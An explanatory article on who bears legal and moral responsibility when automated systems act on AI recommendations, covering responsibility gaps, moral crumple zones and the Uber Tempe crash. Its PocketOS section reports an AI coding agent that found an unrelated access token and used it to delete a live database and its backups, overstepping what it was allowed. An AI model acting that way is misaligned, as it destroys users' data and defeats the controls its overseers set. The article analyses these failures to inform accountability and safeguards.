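# Who is responsible when automated systems carry out an AI's recommendation

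## What happens between an AI recommendation and its effect?

Responsibility for automated AI actions is a problem in law, moral philosophy and software engineering. It arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends something and other software acts on the recommendation without a person approving any step. If someone is then hurt or loses money, several companies may have contributed: the one that trained the AI model, the one that sold a product based on it, the one that used the product, and the one whose machinery carried out the recommendation. Blame, legal liability and the cost of compensation may fall on different parties, and sometimes they fall on nobody. The problem has grown with the spread of AI agents, systems that work toward a goal over several steps by calling software tools, with little or no human approval between steps.

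Suppose a district heating company, which pipes hot water from a central plant to blocks of flats, has bought an AI agent from a vendor. The vendor built the agent on a model trained by another company, the developer. During a frost, the agent wrongly recommends cutting the supply to a substation, a local station that passes heat on to the buildings around it. A valve controller carries out the recommendation within seconds. The company's on-call engineer receives an alert, but the system has no approval step. Pipes burst in 300 flats and a tenant is injured. A separate purchasing agent automatically orders 90,000 euros of replacement heat. The total harm comes to 2 million euros.

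### The links of the chain

An execution chain is the sequence of automated steps between a model's output and its effect in the world. It usually begins with text, because most current agents run on a large language model, which cannot operate equipment directly. According to *How tool use works*, documentation for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request that contains the name of a tool, such as one for closing valves, and the values to feed into it, such as the number of a substation. Ordinary code, in most cases the customer's, reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then produce another request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so a model's developer sometimes controls more of the chain than just the model.

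*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, calls the software that turns a model's outputs into actions the harness. Any approval checkpoint is part of the harness. The harness may pass everything, or it may apply a threshold, for instance by passing payments below a set amount and holding larger ones for a person. In the heating example, the vendor supplied settings that let valve commands through without approval, and the company accepted them.

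The next step is the downstream system, meaning software or machinery that acts on another system's output. The valve controller contains no AI. It checks that the command comes from an authorised sender, then closes the valve. It can't respond to the frost unless somebody has connected it to a thermometer and written a rule about temperature.

The effect can start another chain of actions, as when the purchasing agent orders heat. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes the same pattern in a warehouse, where one made-up inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. The purchasing agent in the heating case may have worked perfectly, since the shortage it bought heat to cover was real by then.

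"Recommendation" is a slightly misleading word for the first step, because it suggests that someone will consider it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the heating case, the recommendation becomes a decision as soon as the settings let it pass. The people who chose those settings made the only human decision about valve closures, and they made it in advance, for closures in general. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, makes little of this distinction. It lists recommendations alongside decisions among the outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

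### Who can change what

Each party controls some links and has no say over others.

| Role | In the heating example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | How the model tends to respond, and what its documentation warns against |
| Provider | The vendor that sells the agent under its own name | Built-in instructions, available tools, default approval settings |
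| Deployer | The heating company | Whether the agent touches valves at all, its permissions, who must approve |
| User | Staff who give the agent its tasks | The wording of the task, and an override if they have one |
| Downstream operator | The heating company again, which runs the valve controller | Which commands the controller accepts, and after what delay or check |

"Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the AI Act, and two related terms in the Act are easy to misread. The table of definitions published by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur defines a "downstream provider" as a company that integrates an AI model into a system, which includes the heating vendor but not the maker of the valve controller. "Operator" in the Act covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. That list does not include a firm that only runs software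 that carries out instructions from other people's agents. IMDA calls such firms "tooling providers" in its account of who supplies what.

The heating company could add a temperature check to its own controller, but if another firm ran the controller, it could only ask that firm to add one. Reid and colleagues make this point about agents that deal with other organisations' agents. As interactions cross company boundaries, the organisation that deployed the agent loses control over the available safeguards. The same thing can happen with one agent and ordinary software, as a small American company discovered in April 2026.

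### What an agent is told and what it can reach

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it met a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway,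 the company that hosted the database. The command deleted the storage volume in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway kept on it.

Customers came to the rental firms' counters on Saturday morning, but the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS resorted to a three-month-old backup. Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that the lost data had been recovered.

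Railway's account, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command but differs about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. These limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for changing domains in the live project might still have deleted the live volume.

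The agent had instructions never to run destructive "git" commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked. Read literally, that rule did not cover a deletion through a hosting company's interface. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, the model generated a list of principles it had violated, which the press reported as a confession or an apology. The list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, and IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain what the agent does.

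IMDA separates two properties that the incident shows coming apart. An agent's autonomy is its freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, and depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. Its action-space is the range of things it can do at all, and depends on its tools and permissions. PocketOS and Cursor had narrowed the autonomy with written rules. The action-space included everything that any password on the machine could unlock, which nobody had intended and, it seems, nobody had checked. IMDA's advice for riskier actions is to put the limit into the tool or the permission, where it holds whatever the model produces. Crane came to the same view: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a model receives before any task.)

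Any one of several parties could have prevented the deletion. Anthropic could have trained a model less inclined to improvise, Cursor could have held the command for approval, and Railway could have asked for confirmation. Railway already had a better safeguard on its website, where deletions took effect only after 48 hours, but deletions by direct command were immediate. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangement, and put off discussing the model. He did not list PocketOS itself, although it kept the token in a file the agent could read and relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab, who had a product to defend, stressed that the agent had misread its task. But Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands, so if the same model made the same request under the same instructions, there would now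 be two days to undo it.

### People who approve, people who can intervene, and nobody

That delay matters because it brings a person back into the chain. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement, from someone who reviews every action to someone who observes and perhaps audits later. To assign responsibility, we should look at what happens when that person does nothing. The chain stops if it needs their approval, but continues if they can only intervene. In some chains, nobody is notified before the harm is done.

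The heating engineer is one of those who can only intervene. How useful that power is depends on timing. Closing a valve takes seconds, but a building in frost takes longer to freeze, so an engineer who read the alert at once, understood it and had the means to override the controller might have saved the pipes. There was no such interval at PocketOS. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. An outsider could still mistake Crane's monitoring for control, and a person in that position risks becoming a moral crumple zone, someone who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails.

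Requiring approval can also give people less control than it suggests. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, asks for permission before it runs a command, but the user's answer then applies permanently to that project or command unless a monitor flags a later use as suspicious. The user may therefore approve a type of action without ever seeing the particular action that causes damage. Users also tire of being asked. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, as summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users of its coding agent had it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. At Cursor, a classifier model allows or blocks some agent actions, so those actions are checked without a person reviewing them. IMDA suggests that companies track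 how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick answers may mean that reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company in IMDA's collection, uses a more selective arrangement. It sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must sign off on another 30%. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By those criteria, the heating company probably should never have let an agent shut off a substation in freezing weather.

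### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing money

Someone can be responsible for the burst pipes in three senses. They are causally responsible if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to the harm. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. They are legally responsible if the law makes them answer for it, usually by paying.

Mark Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a method for the causal part. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. The model's operator is responsible for responding to the prompt, the agent software for acting on the response, however inappropriate, and the tool for granting access. Applied to PocketOS, the principle assigns much of the responsibility to Cursor's harness and Railway's interface. It also explains why Abdelwahab's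 remark that the request was properly authenticated does not settle who is responsible.

The principle works less well for machinery. A valve controller cannot decline a command unless someone has built in a reason to, so responsibility traces back to the people who configured it. Burgess allows for this, holding that components without autonomy are fully determined by their users. Burgess also expects investigations to end more often with a compromise among several parties than with one culprit. Even to reach a compromise, investigators need logs that show which component sent what.

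A complete account of the causes would still not settle who is to blame. Both the developer's training choices and the weather contributed to the burst pipes. People ordinarily blame someone who knew, or should have known, that the harm was coming and could have prevented it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone seems to be needed to answer for a harm but nobody meets conditions like these.

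Courts can order payment without finding anyone blameworthy in that sense. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The heating company may have been negligent when it accepted settings that let valve commands through unreviewed. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* explains that the EU's revised product liability rules impose it on makers of defective AI systems. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of a relationship, such as employment. If the engineer carelessly ignored the alert, the heating company could owe the tenants compensation. Clifford Chance argues that the doctrine would not apply if the only mistake was the AI agent's, because it requires a human wrongdoer.

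## Is anyone morally responsible when no person decided?

If the on-call engineer had shut off the substation by hand in freezing weather, the tenants would have known whom to blame. As it was, people at the developer, the vendor and the heating company had made their choices weeks or months earlier. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether anyone is morally responsible in a case like this.

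Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions. The control condition requires that what happened was sufficiently up to the person, so we normally excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or was at least in a position to know. We therefore normally excuse a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle.

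### Why learning machines seem to leave a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines defeat both conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that nobody fully controls.
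3. The manufacturer and the operator therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work, so the gap will widen.

For ordinary machines, Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a working candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. In Matthias's example, the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times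 will approach the best possible average, but can't predict what the lifts will do on a particular morning. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Matthias sets this aside as "a different point", though much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

The heating agent does not fit the second premise as written. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so it doesn't rewrite its rules as it manages substations. But the argument doesn't depend on learning. Unpredictability is enough for the third premise, and nobody can list in advance how a model will respond to every combination of weather, sensor readings and instructions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that gaps can arise even with systems that do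 not learn, because so many people and components interact.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. In any case, they could not foresee what it would do after learning from experience, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
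- The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Blaming the commanding officer anyway would be unjust.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that have something like ends of their own. He exempts weapons that merely find their own way to a target, and compares them to long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and whoever gives the order to fire accepts that risk. He compares the machines his argument does cover to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. It is debatable whether current AI agents are that independent.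 The agent at PocketOS found a means that nobody had suggested when it searched for another password. The heating agent only recommended closing one of the valves that people had put within its reach, which seems closer to the artillery case.

### Which gaps the heating case opens

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the question of who deserves blame from the question of who pays, which Matthias did not do. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the tenants even if nobody did anything wrong, so Danaher regards a gap in compensation as fairly easy to fill. He is more interested in what he calls the retribution gap. Experiments suggest that people who see a wrong want to punish a culprit in proportion to their fault, and care less about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits more often. But robots lack the mental capacities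 that guilt requires, and their makers will usually have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it.

Danaher argues that this kind of blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness is not enough. By that standard, the heating case may well involve a retribution gap. Accepting the vendor's settings was careless, but probably not so reckless that a manager deserves punishment for a tenant's injury. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution need not object to such a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it, but he worries that people who want a culprit may blame a scapegoat.

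Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Gap | What is missing | Does the heating example open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Only if every company took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for what happened to the people it affected | Yes: the engineer can report that the valve closed, but not why the agent recommended it |
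| Public accountability | A public body that can explain and justify its conduct to citizens | Only if the heating company is a public body or acts for one |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent the harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Yes: nobody had taken on the job of checking valve commands against the weather |

The gap in active responsibility deserves more attention than it gets, because it exists before any pipe bursts, when somebody can still close it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to two causes. Some people do not realise they have a duty, like a manager who believes that side effects are someone else's responsibility. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. More explainable software would help the engineer talk to the tenants, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible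 for checking the temperature.

### Deploying the system was a decision

The heating company could not have predicted this particular mistake, but it could have predicted that an agent with access to valves would sometimes be wrong, and that wrongly closing one in a frost would be expensive. Several philosophers have used this point against Matthias and Sparrow, including Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer in 2018 and Johannes Himmelreich in 2019. They deny that responsibility gaps arise, partly on the grounds that careless use of an unpredictable system is itself blameworthy.

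Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does because the system is autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. Nobody would excuse the engineer on the ground that the vehicle steered itself. So people who believe in gaps must either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even carelessness, which is absurd, or describe a case where it excuses someone who was careful. Königs does not rule out such cases, but he thinks nobody has specified them properly.

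Suppose the vendor had tested the agent on hundreds of simulated frosts, and the heating company had limited it to valves that staff could reopen within minutes. If a combination of sensor faults that no reasonable test would include still led to the closure, and the pipes burst, nobody would have been careless. But it's not obvious that the agent's autonomy makes the difference, since the same could happen with a conventional machine. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made this comparison in 2016, pointing out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took all reasonable precautions, and that we accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas the standard for AI is still in dispute. PocketOS and Railway, for example, disagreed partly over how narrow an access token should be by default.

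Königs also argues that gaps would do little damage even if they existed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can avoid blame will take less care. Königs answers that if a gap opens only where people have taken care, blame still deters the careless. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity nobody minds. This dispute seems to be partly about the word "gap", and Königs's point about incentives doesn't depend on how that word is defined.

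In the heating case as originally told, the reply succeeds because the company can answer for giving the agent unchecked control of the valves. But Königs stipulates that a single engineer designs, programs and operates the vehicle, in order to set aside a different problem. That problem returns when the execution chain runs through several companies. The vendor may have assumed that any heating company would add its own frost protection, while the company may have assumed that a product for heating networks already had some. Both assumptions could be reasonable, but together they leave the valve without frost protection.

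### Many hands

The problem of many hands can arise without any machine. Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say which of them is responsible for the result.

We can tell the two problems apart in a given case by changing one thing at a time. If we keep all the companies but replace the heating agent with an ordinary program in which people wrote every rule, any difficulty that remains is a problem of many hands. If we keep the agent but suppose that one person built, configured and ran it, any difficulty that remains comes from the agent's unpredictability. Most of the trouble in the heating case would remain with ordinary software, because a program with a badly written temperature rule could have closed the same valve, and the companies could still have blamed each other. But an investigator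 could find the faulty rule in an ordinary program and ask who wrote it, whereas the agent may have no such rule.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, mix the two problems when they restate the gap for AI agents. They attribute it to three causes. No single actor controls every link, the system acts faster than people can intervene, and legal and ethical norms have not caught up. The first cause is the problem of many hands. The second is a real loss of control, but it comes from a decision to run the system without a pause, which a company can reverse, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay.

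In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. A second is the belief that software always has bugs, which leaves nobody feeling obliged to answer for a particular one. A third is the habit of blaming the computer, which stops the inquiry before it reaches the people who set the computer up. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products but use licences to disclaim liability for what the products do. All of these have modern versions. Developers warn that models make mistakes, the press reported a model's text about PocketOS as a confession, and the heating vendor's contract could easily disclaim responsibility for burst pipes.

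Nissenbaum's barriers make the responsible people hard to find and let them stay silent, but none of the barriers implies that nobody is responsible. Adding components makes this worse, since responsibility is harder to work out afterwards in more complex systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Both fit the heating case, since the tenants may be unable to find out who was responsible, and the engineer on call had less control than someone in that job should have.

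### Can a company answer, or several?

When many people in one organisation contribute to a harm, we can blame the organisation itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes. The heating company plausibly meets all three conditions, since it has procedures for assessing risk and managers who can refuse a purchase. If the purchasing team relied on the vendor's tests and the engineers relied on the purchasing team, perhaps no employee deserves much blame. But the company could have asked what the agent would do in a frost, and it failed to do so.

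Blaming a company leaves many people unsatisfied. Danaher points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined. Execution chains add another problem, because the developer, the vendor and the heating company have contracts with each other but no shared procedure for weighing evidence and deciding together, so they do not form a group agent. Even where corporate responsibility closes the gap within a company, it can therefore leave one between companies.

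In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the problem in cases with many contributors is an abundance of responsible people, and that philosophers see a shortage only because they equate responsibility with blame. His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an acknowledgement of his part. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.

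Kiener then considers a case with two contributors. Carol writes software for a self-driving car that speeds up when the sensors report a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly when wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because the other's contribution excuses neither of them. Contributing less may weaken the duty to answer, but does not remove it.

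On this view, the vendor and the heating company both owe the tenants an explanation, and perhaps the developer does too. No other reply handles a chain of several firms as well, but this one leaves two doubts. First, the developer of a general-purpose model must try to prevent dangerous outputs, but it is unclear whether that includes an obligation to guard against burst pipes. Second, an answer can be very short. Kiener accepts "I did my best, but I failed" as the core of one, if it is true, so the tenants could get an answer from all three firms and still not know why their heating went off.

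If nobody is already responsible, someone might be able to take on responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) rejects the view that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment in this way, but argues that people can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has occurred. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), argue that everyone with a stake in an opaque medical system should voluntarily take on some responsibility.

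A director of the heating company could make such a commitment before the agent went live. This would probably help, because someone who expects to face the tenants has a reason to ask about frost. But the director cannot commit the vendor, and each company has a reason to let another go first, especially if its lawyers fear that a moral statement will sound like a legal admission. The requirement of high standing also matters, because without it a company could find a junior employee to sign.

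Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Danaher discusses a proposal of this sort, which treats the senior managers of a robot company like military commanders who answer for their troops. Announcing the rule beforehand makes it fairer to apply. For execution chains, a workable norm might be that whoever gives an agent power over machinery answers for what the agent does with it. Under that norm the heating company would be responsible, although the vendor's default settings make even this less clear.

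Königs's discussion gives a reason to be cautious about trying to close a responsibility gap by changing our customs. That would work if a gap only meant that our present customs fail to identify anyone, but Matthias and Sparrow think that blaming these people would be unjust, and a new custom can be unjust too. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace such disagreements to an older question about reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude. Tigard's position is easier to defend if being responsible just is being a fitting target of those attitudes within our practices than if responsibility rests on facts about control and knowledge that practices merely track. The heating company had enough control and knowledge to be responsible under either view, so it hardly matters in that case which is right.

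### Could the AI itself be responsible?

The case for blaming the AI agent starts with companies, which can be responsible under List and Pettit's conditions even though they have no feelings or body. List argued in 2021 that if judgement and control are enough for a group agent to be responsible, a sufficiently capable AI system might one day qualify on the same terms. Current models can already state a rule, apply it to a new case and change course after a correction. Ordinary people also seem willing to blame machines. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy.

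The same study gives a reason to distrust that willingness. People blamed the robot less when it explained what it was doing, although an explanation does not change whether the robot had the capacities that responsibility requires. Danaher warns that a manufacturer could exploit such quirks by designing robots that draw blame away from the company.

Sparrow argues against holding the machine responsible, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. We would have to feel that we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Danaher doubts that machines have the relevant beliefs and intentions, since a program can pursue a goal very effectively without anything that works like an intention or any sensitivity to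 moral reasons. Medsker and Virmani add that engineers call a system "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, which does not imply that it can give itself moral law, the meaning of autonomy in Kant's tradition.

Sparrow's requirement of suffering is probably too strong, because it would also excuse companies. But unlike the heating agent, a company has assets to lose and a reputation to protect, it persists after the accident, and its members can reform it because they understand why people are angry. The agent has no money, and the vendor can replace its underlying model overnight. The agent at PocketOS lost nothing by its supposed confession, which did nothing to prevent another deletion.

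Some lawyers have suggested making AI agents legal persons. The law could do this without settling the moral question, since it already treats companies as persons for practical reasons. According to Clifford Chance, supporters say such an agent could hold insurance and give victims someone to sue. Critics reply that the people behind it would escape responsibility too easily, and that an owner or insurer would have to pay any penalty in the end.

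## Who gets blamed in practice?

After an accident, the public and the courts sometimes blame the nearest human operator, which protects the technology at the operator's expense. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash and protect the driver.

### How operators come to take the blame

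Elish's two main cases are older than today's AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators could not read one crucial water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes and had cut corners on valve tests to save money.

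Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, and CNN didn't mention what Airbus knew until the second half of its story.

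Elish traces the blame partly to design. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the emergencies to people, who are then out of practice. Certification makes this worse because, under American rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

The press also affects who gets blamed, because the first stories appear before anyone has examined the design. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the software error, and nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the first press reports. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake".

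These case studies show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. Elish did not count the accidents in which operators escaped blame, and she says that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. The operators in both cases also made mistakes, so the dispute is about how much blame they deserved.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

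- 5.6 seconds before impact, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to brake in an emergency only if braking could prevent the crash altogether, so it left the response to Vasquez.
- About 1 second before impact, Vasquez looked up from the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
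- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had removed several other protections. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the footage,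 although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency investigates accidents to explain them and, under its rules, does not assign fault or blame.

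Others had begun to assign blame before that report. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault". In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished, a county prosecutor announced in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the prosecutor gave no further reasons. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that in the same letter the prosecutor recommended that the police look further into Vasquez's conduct. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that putting her in the car alone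 had made a crash only a matter of time.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death and was breaking her employer's rules. The unequal treatment of her and Uber fits Elish's account better. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, and found that Uber had not guarded against it. Yet only Vasquez was convicted. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported for Fortune, and courts sometimes hold companies responsible as well as drivers. In Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida jury assigned part of the fault for a fatal crash to the carmaker.

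### Experiments on shared mistakes

Experiments can test whether people blame the human more when everything else is equal. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a paper published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories both made a mistake, with the main driver failing to swerve and the backup failing to intervene. The 786 people included in the analysis of the first study rated human drivers about 17 points higher than machines for blame and causal responsibility.

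People blamed machines less when the machines shared the car with a person. A machine acting as the main driver received a blame score of 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. (These scores combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer.) But when only one driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally. The difference also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

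The humans in these stories were at least able to act. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* comes closer to Elish's point. Its participants read about drivers whose ability to avoid a crash had deteriorated, in some versions because their minds had wandered. They accepted that these drivers were less able to intervene, but still blamed them more than anyone else. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly reports that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

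People can hold someone more responsible without punishing them more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their own pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They considered those who followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who followed a human's, but punished both groups equally.

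### When the AI agent chooses the means

Other results conflict with Elish. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The study compared machine drivers with human ones, so it doesn't test how much people blame a person who is supervising a machine.

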